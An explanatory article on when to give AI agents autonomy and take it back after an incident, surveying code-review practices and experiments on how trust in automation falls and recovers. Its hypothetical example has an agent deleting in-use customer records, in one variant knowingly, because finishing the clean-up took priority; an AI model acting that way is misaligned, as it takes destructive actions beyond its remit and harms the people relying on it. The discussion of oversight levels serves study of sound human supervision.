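# Asymmetric trust and the withdrawal of AI autonomy after an incident

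## What does it mean to give an AI system autonomy and take it back?

The autonomy level of an AI system is how much the system may do before a human must approve or check its work. Organisations that use AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) tend to raise this level as an agent builds up a record of safe work. When the agent fails, they have to decide whether to lower it. Revocation means lowering the level after evidence of a problem, by anything from one step to full suspension. Restoration means giving the lost autonomy back. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in automation for decades, and have often found in experiments that trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. More recently, software companies have begun to write rules for promoting and demoting AI agents, based mostly on counts of successes and failures.

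A hypothetical company uses one AI agent to maintain its software. For each task, such as updating a library or deleting old files, the agent writes a plan and then carries it out. At first, an engineer reads and approves every plan. After 5,000 tasks without a serious failure, the company stops requiring human review for plans it classes as low-risk. Some weeks later, one of those plans, a routine clean-up, deletes customer records that were still in use, and some of the data is never recovered. The company must now decide what the agent will be allowed to do the next day.

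### Why companies relax review

People relax review for good reasons, even if it can look careless afterward, and the main one is that reviewers run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that had told its developers to double their output. Pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally approves) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while approvals without any comment about doubled. Reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers experience this change, links the same pressure to fatigue and to shallow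 or skipped review.

The numbers at AI companies are larger still. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing each day in the main code repository of the AI company Anthropic rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Their team, which builds the coding agent Claude Code, treats human time as the scarce resource and aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who can be the author of the change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator METR, finds that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. If companies respond by giving agents bigger tasks, each plan a reviewer opens will contain more decisions to check.

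Waiting for a human can also do harm. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in Microsoft's cloud network, where a fault can spread within seconds and a human engineer needs minutes to hours to investigate and fix it. For the incidents that the agents handled alone, resolution time fell from hours to minutes.

On the Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that someone later had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. At the company with the doubling order, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. So ordinary quality seems to have held up while people read less of the code. But a company could learn almost nothing about the chance of a disaster from months of falling revert rates, because they count only mistakes that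 somebody noticed and count them all equally. A clean-up that destroys customer records adds one to the total, and so does a misaligned button.

Developers disagree about how far AI autonomy should go. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review, and contrasts it with developers who think people must stay accountable at every step. Most schemes now in use fall in between. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the open-source project PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-checking company Sonar describe similar arrangements in which people still review risky changes.

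### The autonomy ladder

Malik defines a scale of autonomy levels for the network agents. The first four apply to almost any agent because each is defined by when a person looks at the work.

| Level | What happens | The software agent at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Advisory | The system advises and a person acts | The agent writes the plan; an engineer carries it out |
| 1. Supervised | The system acts after approval | An engineer approves the plan; the agent carries it out |
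| 2. Monitored | The system acts and a person checks afterwards | The agent carries out the plan; an engineer reads the log the next day |
| 3. Autonomous | The system acts unchecked | The agent carries out the plan and no engineer looks |

Malik adds a fifth rung, on which the agent may refine its own operating procedures. This rung widens what the agent can change but has little to do with how closely anyone checks it, so four rungs are enough for thinking about review.

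The invented company moved its low-risk plans directly from level 1 to level 3. If it had stopped at level 2, an engineer reading the log might have caught an odd clean-up before the one that did the damage.

"Unchecked" on the top rung means unchecked by people. Automated checks usually remain, and some companies run many of them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that puts certain AI-generated changes through safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. Changes that pass all of these land after a set delay, and any change that fails a stage goes to a person. For changes written by people, RADAR explicitly separates levels 2 and 3. Some changes land at once and get human review later. A stricter test decides which changes need no human review, and by default only the 5% with the lowest risk scores are eligible for it.

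An agent seldom has the same level of autonomy for every task. The Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvers, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person. Malik's agents have a separate level for each category of incident. The software agent in the example has level 3 for low-risk plans and level 1 for the rest, and its permissions could be divided further, so that it could edit files without review but not delete them. When a company grants autonomy separately for different tasks, it can also withdraw it for some tasks and leave the rest unchanged.

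Revocation changes what an agent may do next but doesn't repair any damage. It is easy to confuse with rollback, which undoes an action the agent has already taken. If an agent deletes records during a clean-up, restoring them from a backup leaves it free to run the same kind of clean-up again that afternoon. A company needs both, but one that is very good at rollback can be slower to revoke autonomy, at least where it can reverse the damage.

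### Trust, reliance and warranted confidence

When people say that a company "lost trust" in its agent, they may mean that the engineers feel differently about the agent, that they use it differently, or that the evidence about it has changed. One of these often changes without the others, and a good revocation rule has to distinguish them.

*Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for a rating. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output without checking it or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See place trust partway along a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to action, and other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust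 a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also matter.

Warranted confidence is the confidence that the evidence supports, regardless of what anyone feels. Lee and See's related idea of calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. But nobody at the company can directly observe what the agent can do, so a rule can only use the agent's track record, some test results and knowledge of how the agent works.

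The track record supports less than it seems to. Suppose that each task carries the same small chance of a serious failure, independently of the others. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, a run of 5,000 clean tasks would come up less than 1% of the time, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the chance were 1 in 5,000, the probability of a clean run would be

(1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.37,

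which is nothing unusual. An agent that does serious damage once in 5,000 tasks could easily have produced this record. There is also the awkward fact that an engineer read every plan while the record was building up. If engineers sent back a few dangerous plans along the way, the count of serious failures stayed at zero, and that zero belongs to the agent and the engineers together. The company then removed the engineers.

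In the example, each of the three can move while the other two stay put.

Only the engineers' trust changes when they read about a disaster at another firm that involved a different agent built on a different model. They rate their own agent lower the next day, but the evidence about it has hardly changed, and it still runs low-risk plans without review because company policy allows it.

In a busy week, reliance on an AI system can increase without any change in trust. An engineer who normally reads high-risk plans carefully might have forty waiting and approve most after a glance, but would still rate their trust in the system the same as last month. This may partly explain the doubling of silent approvals in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, though the counts alone don't show whether reviewers were tired or had good reason to stop worrying.

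When the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model overnight, only warranted confidence changes, because the 5,000 tasks are now largely the record of a different system. If nobody tells the engineers, they feel and act exactly as before.

Both too much and too little trust in automation do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. Researchers call inappropriate reliance like the crew's misuse, and the rejection of useful automation disuse. The invented company can make either mistake after an incident.

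### Four choices in a revocation rule

Any rule for taking autonomy back, including an unwritten one that a manager makes up on the morning after, settles four matters.

1. The trigger is the event or measurement that sets off the cut. It could be one act of serious damage, a failure rate above some limit, or a near miss that harmed nobody.
2. The depth and scope of the cut are how many rungs the agent falls and for which work. The company could put only clean-ups back under approval, or all low-risk plans, or suspend the agent altogether, or do the same to every agent built on the same model.
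3. The weight left to the old track record is how much the 5,000 tasks still count. At one extreme is a reset, which treats the agent as if it had no record. At the other, the company adds one failure to the tally and carries on counting.
4. The path to restoration is what has to happen before the agent regains the lost level: a repair, a waiting period, a number of clean tasks under review, or some mixture.

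Malik's network agents gain and lose autonomy under written rules. If the failure rate in one category of incident passes a threshold within a time window, the agent automatically drops to a lower level for that category. If failures spike across all categories, the whole system can fall back to advisory mode. Repeated overrides by engineers trigger a review and possibly a demotion. To move up a level, an agent must meet set thresholds for a minimum period on measures that include its success rate, the share of its actions that are unnecessary or wrong, and the frequency of rollbacks. A demoted agent presumably has to pass the same test to regain its level.

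A rule like this suits frequent, modest failures, the kind network repair mostly produces. It would work badly for the deleted customer records. If the company's rule lowers the agent's autonomy level after five failures in the last hundred clean-ups, the clean-up that deleted the records counts as only one failure, and the agent keeps its level.

The four choices interact, so it is a mistake to judge a rule by its depth alone. Suppose the agent runs 50 low-risk plans a day. Suspending it for three days holds up 150 plans. Moving it down to level 1 until it has completed another 5,000 clean tasks sounds milder, but lasts 100 working days. If an engineer needs ten minutes to review each plan, this option also requires more than 800 hours of review, about one person's full working day every day until it ends. The company relaxed review because it did not have that person to spare. Unless it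 finds someone, engineers will only glance at the plans before approving them.

### Why people's reactions complicate the rule

The simplest rule is to cut an agent's autonomy when engineers lose trust in it and restore it when they feel comfortable again, but this rule will overreact to some events and underreact to others because people react most to what is vivid. It has some merit, since people who work beside an agent notice things that metrics miss. But after the records were deleted, the engineers may demand that the company suspend every agent it has, including ones that cannot delete anything, and the company then spends months on reviews that protect it from very little. The same engineers may shrug at a plan that would have erased all the backups and failed only because the agent lacked a permission. They aren't upset because nothing broke, even though the plan is at least as bad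 a sign about the agent as the deletion was.

The opposite approach is to compute the agent's level from the evidence and ignore feelings. But the engineers still have to carry out the rule. If the agent stays at level 3 after destroying customer data, engineers who no longer trust it may read every plan anyway, or quietly do the clean-ups by hand, as the operators in the paper mills might have done. If it goes back to level 1 after a near miss that nobody minded, engineers who still trust it will approve its plans unread. In both cases the official autonomy level no longer matches the real one, and the company doesn't know how much checking its agent gets.

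Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A company can therefore change how people rely on an AI system without first changing how much they trust it, for example by giving reviewers more time or by blocking a plan until someone has opened it. How far a company can do this depends on how strongly people react to a failure and how long the reaction lasts.

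## How far does trust fall after an automated system fails, and how does it recover?

In laboratory experiments, one failure by an automated system usually lowers trust more than one success raises it, often about three times as much. Further successes then restore the trust. Researchers have seen this pattern since the early 1990s. Some of it follows from arithmetic and would appear even in a person who weighed the evidence perfectly, so the pattern doesn't by itself prove that people overreact when machines fail.

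### The size of the drop

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray then fitted an equation in which trust depends on the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Because each rating depends partly on the last one, a fault still affects trust after the pump is working again.

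Manzey and colleagues found the same pattern in 2012 with a different simulated system. Their participants saw the system succeed 20 times and fail once or twice, rated their trust five times, and trusted it much less after it failed. But neither experiment included enough failures per person to show much about how far trust falls after a typical failure.

Yang and colleagues therefore used an automated aid that failed often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The 75 participants, mostly in their twenties, looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 memory trials. On each trial, they picked which of two images they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, and learned whether that choice was correct. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers scored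 from 0 to 100.

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fairest comparison is between cases that differ only in the aid's advice. When the person was right both times, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2, a ratio of 3.1. When the person was wrong both times, the ratio was 2.6. It therefore took about three good recommendations to make up for one bad one.

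The table also shows outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. People who started with the right answer and got bad advice lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up wrong but only 3.7 if they stuck to their answer, though the advice was equally bad in both cases. Yang and colleagues find this disconcerting, since the aid only influences the outcome and the person makes the final choice. Part of the gap may arise because people presumably follow bad advice more often when they trust the aid more, and so have more trust to lose.

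Outcome bias may be one reason the hypothetical company's engineers would react little to a near miss. In the experiment, though, a harmless error reduced trust only about a quarter less than a harmful one did, and it still reduced trust around three times as much as a success raised it. A near miss at a company may reduce trust much less, because often nobody tells the engineers that it happened.

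People also compare the aid with themselves. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's wrong answer and by 1.2 points when the person was already right, which Yang and colleagues call a contrast effect. They also expected an error to reduce trust more when the person would not have made it themselves. The average losses fit that prediction (5.0 points against 4.2), but the difference could well be chance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, an agent that makes a mistake any engineer would have avoided will lose more trust than one that makes a subtle mistake with the same consequences.

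### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a simple model. A person carries two numbers: α for good experience with the machine and β for bad experience. Their starting values reflect the person's attitude before the first task. Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The model's prediction of trust is the share of good experience in the total:

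trust = α / (α + β)

The Beta model is named after the Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a proportion. If the weights on successes and failures are both 1, the person is just counting them. This is the textbook way to estimate a constant success rate, so a person who counts this way has no bias against failures.

Suppose the tally stands at 12 successes (α) and 2 failures (β), so trust is 12/14 = 0.857. One more success would raise it to 13/15 = 0.867, a gain of about 0.01. One failure with a weight of 1 would instead lower it to 12/15 = 0.80, a loss of about 0.057. The loss is six times the gain, even though this person gives successes and failures equal weight. The asymmetry comes from the good record, which has already brought trust close to 1 and left it little room to rise. With equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success does whenever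 α is larger than β, and the loss is exactly α/β times the gain.

Now suppose that the person gives failures three times the weight of successes. The same failure takes trust to 12/17, or 0.706.

Trust returns to 0.857 when the person again has six units of good experience (α) for every unit of bad (β). After a failure of weight 1, β is 3, so α has to rise from 12 to 18, which takes 6 successes. After a failure of weight 3, β is 5, so α has to rise from 12 to 30, which takes 18.

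| Tally before the failure | Weight of the failure | Trust before | Trust after | Successes needed to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 and 2 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.800 | 6 |
| 12 and 2 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.706 | 18 |
| 120 and 20 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.851 | 6 |
| 120 and 20 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.839 | 18 |

At the same success rate, a longer record makes the drop in trust after a failure much smaller, but recovery takes just as many successes, and a very reliable machine needs a great many. Suppose a person gives successes and failures equal weight and has seen 999 successes and 1 failure. A second failure lowers that person's trust only from 0.999 to 0.998, but undoing the drop takes another 999 successes. Slow recovery is therefore not a sign of bias. A large drop after a long record would be, unless the person suspects that the machine has changed.

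It can be reasonable to suspect after a failure that the machine's ability has changed. In Lee and Moray's plant, the first fault came on trial 26, and a participant might sensibly have concluded that the pump had just broken. If so, the earlier good trials were no longer much of a guide to how it would perform next. The Beta model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the machine's ability stays constant.

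Even without the model, anyone whose trust in a mostly reliable machine has settled must lose more trust per failure, on average, than they gain per success, however they reason. Suppose an aid is right on 80 tasks out of 100 and a person's trust ends up where it started. The 80 gains and 20 losses must cancel, so the average loss is four times the average gain. Finding that failures move trust more than successes do is therefore not enough to show that people are irrational.

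The level at which trust settles is better evidence. In the Beta model, trust in a machine with success rate r approaches

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

which equals r if the weights are equal. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people's final ratings averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If those ratings had settled, they would fit a person who gives a failure between 1.4 and 2 times the weight of a success. That looks like a real tilt against failures, though a moderate one. But the calculation assumes that a mark at 70 on the line means "right 70% of the time", and nobody asked the participants to use it that way.

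Guo and Yang fitted the weights directly to data from 39 people, who each did 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. For most people, the failure weight was larger than the success weight. The Beta model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.14 for another model of trust. The Beta model received each person's first ten ratings and a new one every ten trials, which made prediction easier. Guo and Yang also had to leave out some of the other two models' usual inputs, so the comparison may favor their own model.

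Giving failures extra weight is sometimes reasonable. Someone who wants to know how often an aid is right should weight every case equally. But Lee and See define trust in terms of reaching a goal while vulnerable, so it matters that some failures do far more harm than a success does good. A single trust rating combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. If the rating falls after an incident, a company can't tell which of the two its engineers have revised.

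### What a tally leaves out

People's trust doesn't quite follow the Beta model, in which every failure counts equally and the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from a simulated AI classifier. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The classifier made either no false alarms or one, which was mild or severe and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

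Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, after a severe error on the last image. After a mild error on the same image, it was 3.35. Both groups had seen 13 successes and one failure, so counting errors alone would predict equal trust. One participant said the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the detailed comparisons, this effect was clear only among the military operators, whose trust after a severe final error was 0.85 points lower than that of people who saw no error.

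The timing of the error mattered less on its own. Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, whereas some earlier robot experiments had found that early errors do more damage. Freel and colleagues asked for a trust rating only once, after the last image, so people who saw the error at the end had no later successes to help rebuild their trust. Their lower average could reflect either a larger drop in trust or the lack of a chance to recover.

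Trust also varies from person to person. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by how well the model predicted their ratings and by how low those ratings were, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, with trust that moved with the drones' performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept swinging widely. "Disbelievers" had little trust throughout, and four people almost always gave very low ratings whatever the drones did.

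These differences would cause problems for a company that cut an agent's autonomy whenever its engineers lost trust. A disbeliever on the team would want the agent back under review before it had failed, and an oscillator would change their mind repeatedly. The agent's autonomy would then depend on who was on shift. Averaging the judgments of a large team helps, but many agents have only a few overseers.

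People's general inclination to trust machines seems to affect their level of trust in an automated aid more than how that trust changes after each success or failure. Yang and colleagues measured this inclination beforehand with a questionnaire. People with higher scores trusted the aid more at the end, but the study found no sign that they reacted differently from others to single successes and failures.

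### When an unreliable machine gets better

Companies usually try to fix an agent after an incident, so it matters whether people notice when a machine improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to identify the dominant colour in images over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. Trust fell in the group whose aid improved from 50% reliability, no better than chance, to 100%, but rose in the group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start to use automation only once it is reliable enough.

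The Beta model could not reproduce the fall in trust in the first group. By the end every recommendation was right, so α was growing, β was constant and trust should have risen. An article from Dalhousie University, where the experimenters work, gives a likely reason. Participants never learned which answers were correct, and people who had decided early that the aid was unreliable may have stopped checking it. Even those who kept checking would have had difficulty judging it, because someone who gets 70% of the images right alone will disagree with a perfect aid on the other 30%, and without feedback each disagreement can look like another error by the aid.

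Feedback doesn't seem to be enough to make trust follow changes in an aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, told 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability and in the group whose aid got worse by the same amount. Trust was higher throughout in the group that started with the good aid, even after that aid had become useless, which suggests that first impressions persisted despite a lot of contrary evidence.

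Holland and Neyedli's suggestion that feedback stabilised trust is doubtful, because an earlier experiment from the same laboratory also found flat trust without giving feedback. In that experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people gave their own answer, saw the aid's recommendation, then decided whether to switch. Of the three experiments, only the one by Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell. In all three, trust did not rise when an aid's reliability climbed from 50% to 100%.

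In the switching experiment, Holland and colleagues also calculated how often people who disagreed with the aid changed their answer to match it in each block of trials. This share drifted up in the group whose aid improved and down in the group whose aid got worse. Each trend was small enough to be chance on its own, but the difference between the two groups was clear. So people's reliance followed the aid's reliability to some extent, while their trust ratings stayed the same.

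This is encouraging for restoring autonomy, but it suggests that surveys may miss the recovery. If the invented company repairs its agent and then asks the engineers how much they trust it, they may give the same low rating for months. By logging how often they change or reject the agent's plans, the company could see much earlier that they have started to rely on it again. It could also see whether they are relying on it too much.

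### Apologies and explanations

Designers have tried to restore trust faster by having machines apologise, explain themselves or promise to do better. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. They combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at repair with no attempt. The attempts had a statistically significant effect, with apologies and explanations doing best, but Esterwood calls the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

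Repeated failures make trust harder to repair. *Robot* (2023), from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, in which 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored its perceived trustworthiness. Esterwood worries that a robot that has really improved may never get the chance to prove it. That worry is fair, but these participants had just watched the robot fail three times, and it would be strange if a few words had made them trust it as much as before.

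*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how an apology from a four-legged robot affects trust after a failure. In one task, 30 participants built a wall of foam bricks while the robot fetched materials, and in another the robot counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire at every step.

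In the delivery task, trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.8, recovering 38%. It is hard to know how much of the recovery the apology caused, because no comparison group saw the robot fail without apologising. Trust might have recovered somewhat anyway as the shock wore off.

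On the separate questions, ratings of whether the robot "meets task needs" fell from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery. The apology brought ratings of its friendliness and communication back to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency recovered only to the low 60s.

They were right to keep those apart, because the apology gave them no evidence that the robot would deliver the next brick. If an apology fully restored trust, engineers would go back to relying on an agent as faulty as it was before, so the small effect in the meta-analysis is mostly good news for safety. An explanation can be different, because it may identify a cause that somebody can check and repair. If the invented company's agent deleted live records because it misread a date, and an engineer fixes the date handling and tests it, people should have good reason to trust it more, though the test justifies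 far more of that trust than the explanation does.

### Mistakes and choices

The agent might instead have noticed that the records were still in use and deleted them anyway because finishing the clean-up had priority. The damage would be the same, but many people would feel differently about the agent.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using a simulated military mission. A partner, either a robot or a virtual human, led the participant along a route and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and picked the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner on ability (whether it had the skills), benevolence (whether its priorities matched theirs and it cared about their welfare) and integrity (whether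 it followed principles they accepted).

All three ratings recovered after the partner explained that it had made an error, but only the ability rating recovered after it explained that it had made a choice. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a human. Kox and colleagues conclude that trust is harder to repair after a harmful choice than after an error.

A report by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) seems to contradict this. It found that failures of ability affected people's view of a robot much more than failures of benevolence or integrity. Both findings can be true, since Kox and colleagues studied what restores trust, while AFRL compared how much different violations damage it. People may lose more trust at first in a robot that can't do its job, but regain less in one that knowingly risked someone's safety.

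Other experiments suggest that the type of failure affects which type of trust people lose. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), violations of integrity did more harm to moral trust in a robot, while failures of competence harmed trust in its performance. After either type of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or an offer of compensation. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. They were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented the breach as a matter of integrity and then denied it.

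It is often reasonable to forgive a choice less than an error. An agent that puts speed before safety is likely to do so again wherever the two conflict, including in tasks where it has never failed, while a misread date may affect only tasks that involve dates. But some choices come from one badly written instruction that takes a minute to correct, and some errors reveal a weakness that affects everything the machine does. A company should care about how much of the machine's work the cause affects, and whether the failure was an error or a choice is only a rough guide to that.

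The participants in the military simulation also received the partner's explanation for its actions and had little reason to doubt it, whereas engineers who investigate a real incident have to establish the cause themselves.

### Short tasks and cheap failures

Most of these experiments were short and little was at stake. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most participants finished the 40 trials in about nine minutes, for a bonus of up to five dollars. Lee and Moray's experiment was unusually long, at three days. None of the experiments followed people for months after a failure, so when researchers report that trust returns slowly, they mean over dozens or hundreds of trials, which can't be converted into weeks of work with an AI agent.

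Trust ratings are crude too. Yang and colleagues note that their single line may miss parts of trust. This matters for the robot's apology, because a single line would not distinguish a recovery in friendliness from a recovery in competence. Measuring behaviour has its own problems. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) put 75 people in a virtual-reality maze with a drone that gave advice, to test whether they would stop following it sooner after an error or after a choice. So few people followed the drone in the first place that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

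The laboratory and the invented company differ most in how often things fail. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes 12 mistakes in 40 trials, so participants soon learn how often to expect a mistake and how it affects them. An engineer whose agent does serious damage once in 5,000 tasks may see a single serious failure in months of work. The engineer then has almost no experience from which to judge whether it was bad luck or the first of several failures, and participants' average reaction to a wrong guess about a picture is a poor guide to what the engineer will do next.

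## Do people and AI reviewers react this way to today's AI systems?

People who use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on them less after learning that the models were wrong. But often nobody tells them about the errors, and they keep following bad advice. AI systems that check each other's work behave somewhat similarly. Most of the capable ones stop checking a partner that seems reliable and start again when they detect a failure. The sharp drops in the older automation experiments therefore provide some evidence about visible failures but very little about hidden ones.

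### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people abandon machines after seeing them err. In five studies, people chose whether to bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human, usually themselves. The forecasts were of either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, some participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the truth, some saw how the human's did, some saw both and some saw neither.

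Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as much in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, and this generally held even for those who had watched it beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who saw their own errors lost less confidence in themselves, and that loss could be due to chance.

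Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount, and in the student task the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average. Nobody saw a single failure after a long clean record, so the studies don't show that one mistake ruins a machine's reputation. Participants who had expected better from a model built by "thoughtful analysts" were right to think less of it, but they made a mistake by switching to a less accurate forecaster.

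Later research finds less hostility to AI overall. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 76,142 people, finds an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and close to zero in the most recent years. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, another meta-analysis, with 82,078 participants, finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) finds no bias against algorithms when people evaluated answers to economic questions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, both people at the US Military Academy and members of the public rejected an algorithm's correct advice (about 45%) more often than they followed its incorrect advice.

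None of this shows how people react to errors, because someone can like or dislike an algorithm without having seen it fail. Before people saw any of the model's results, they were more confident in it than in the human, so Dietvorst and colleagues didn't find a general dislike of algorithms either.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the reaction itself. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

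People's bids fell by only 6 cents, which is arguably too little. If the tool kept the same success rate, someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 45 cents after seeing one failure in ten and 25 cents after seeing five, a drop of 20 cents. People also undervalued the tool that failed once in ten. But they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

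Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The difference was about a cent and could be due to chance, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that people punish a machine more for mistakes they would have avoided themselves.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, registering their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

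In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants changed their answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

| Final question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
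| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One the person was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person was sure about and had right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the person was sure about and had right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The 420 participants in the third experiment were on average 95% confident in their initial answer to the final question, which was correct. Among those who had been told the correct answers to earlier questions, an assistant that had been right four times still persuaded 67% to change their answer, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Among those who hadn't been told, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. That difference could easily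 be chance, so their behavior didn't show that they could tell the two assistants apart.

The 67% is also worrying because these people had learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable, and then followed it when it was wrong more often than people who had received no feedback. An engineer who has seen thousands of good plans from an agent may approve a dangerous one for the same reason.

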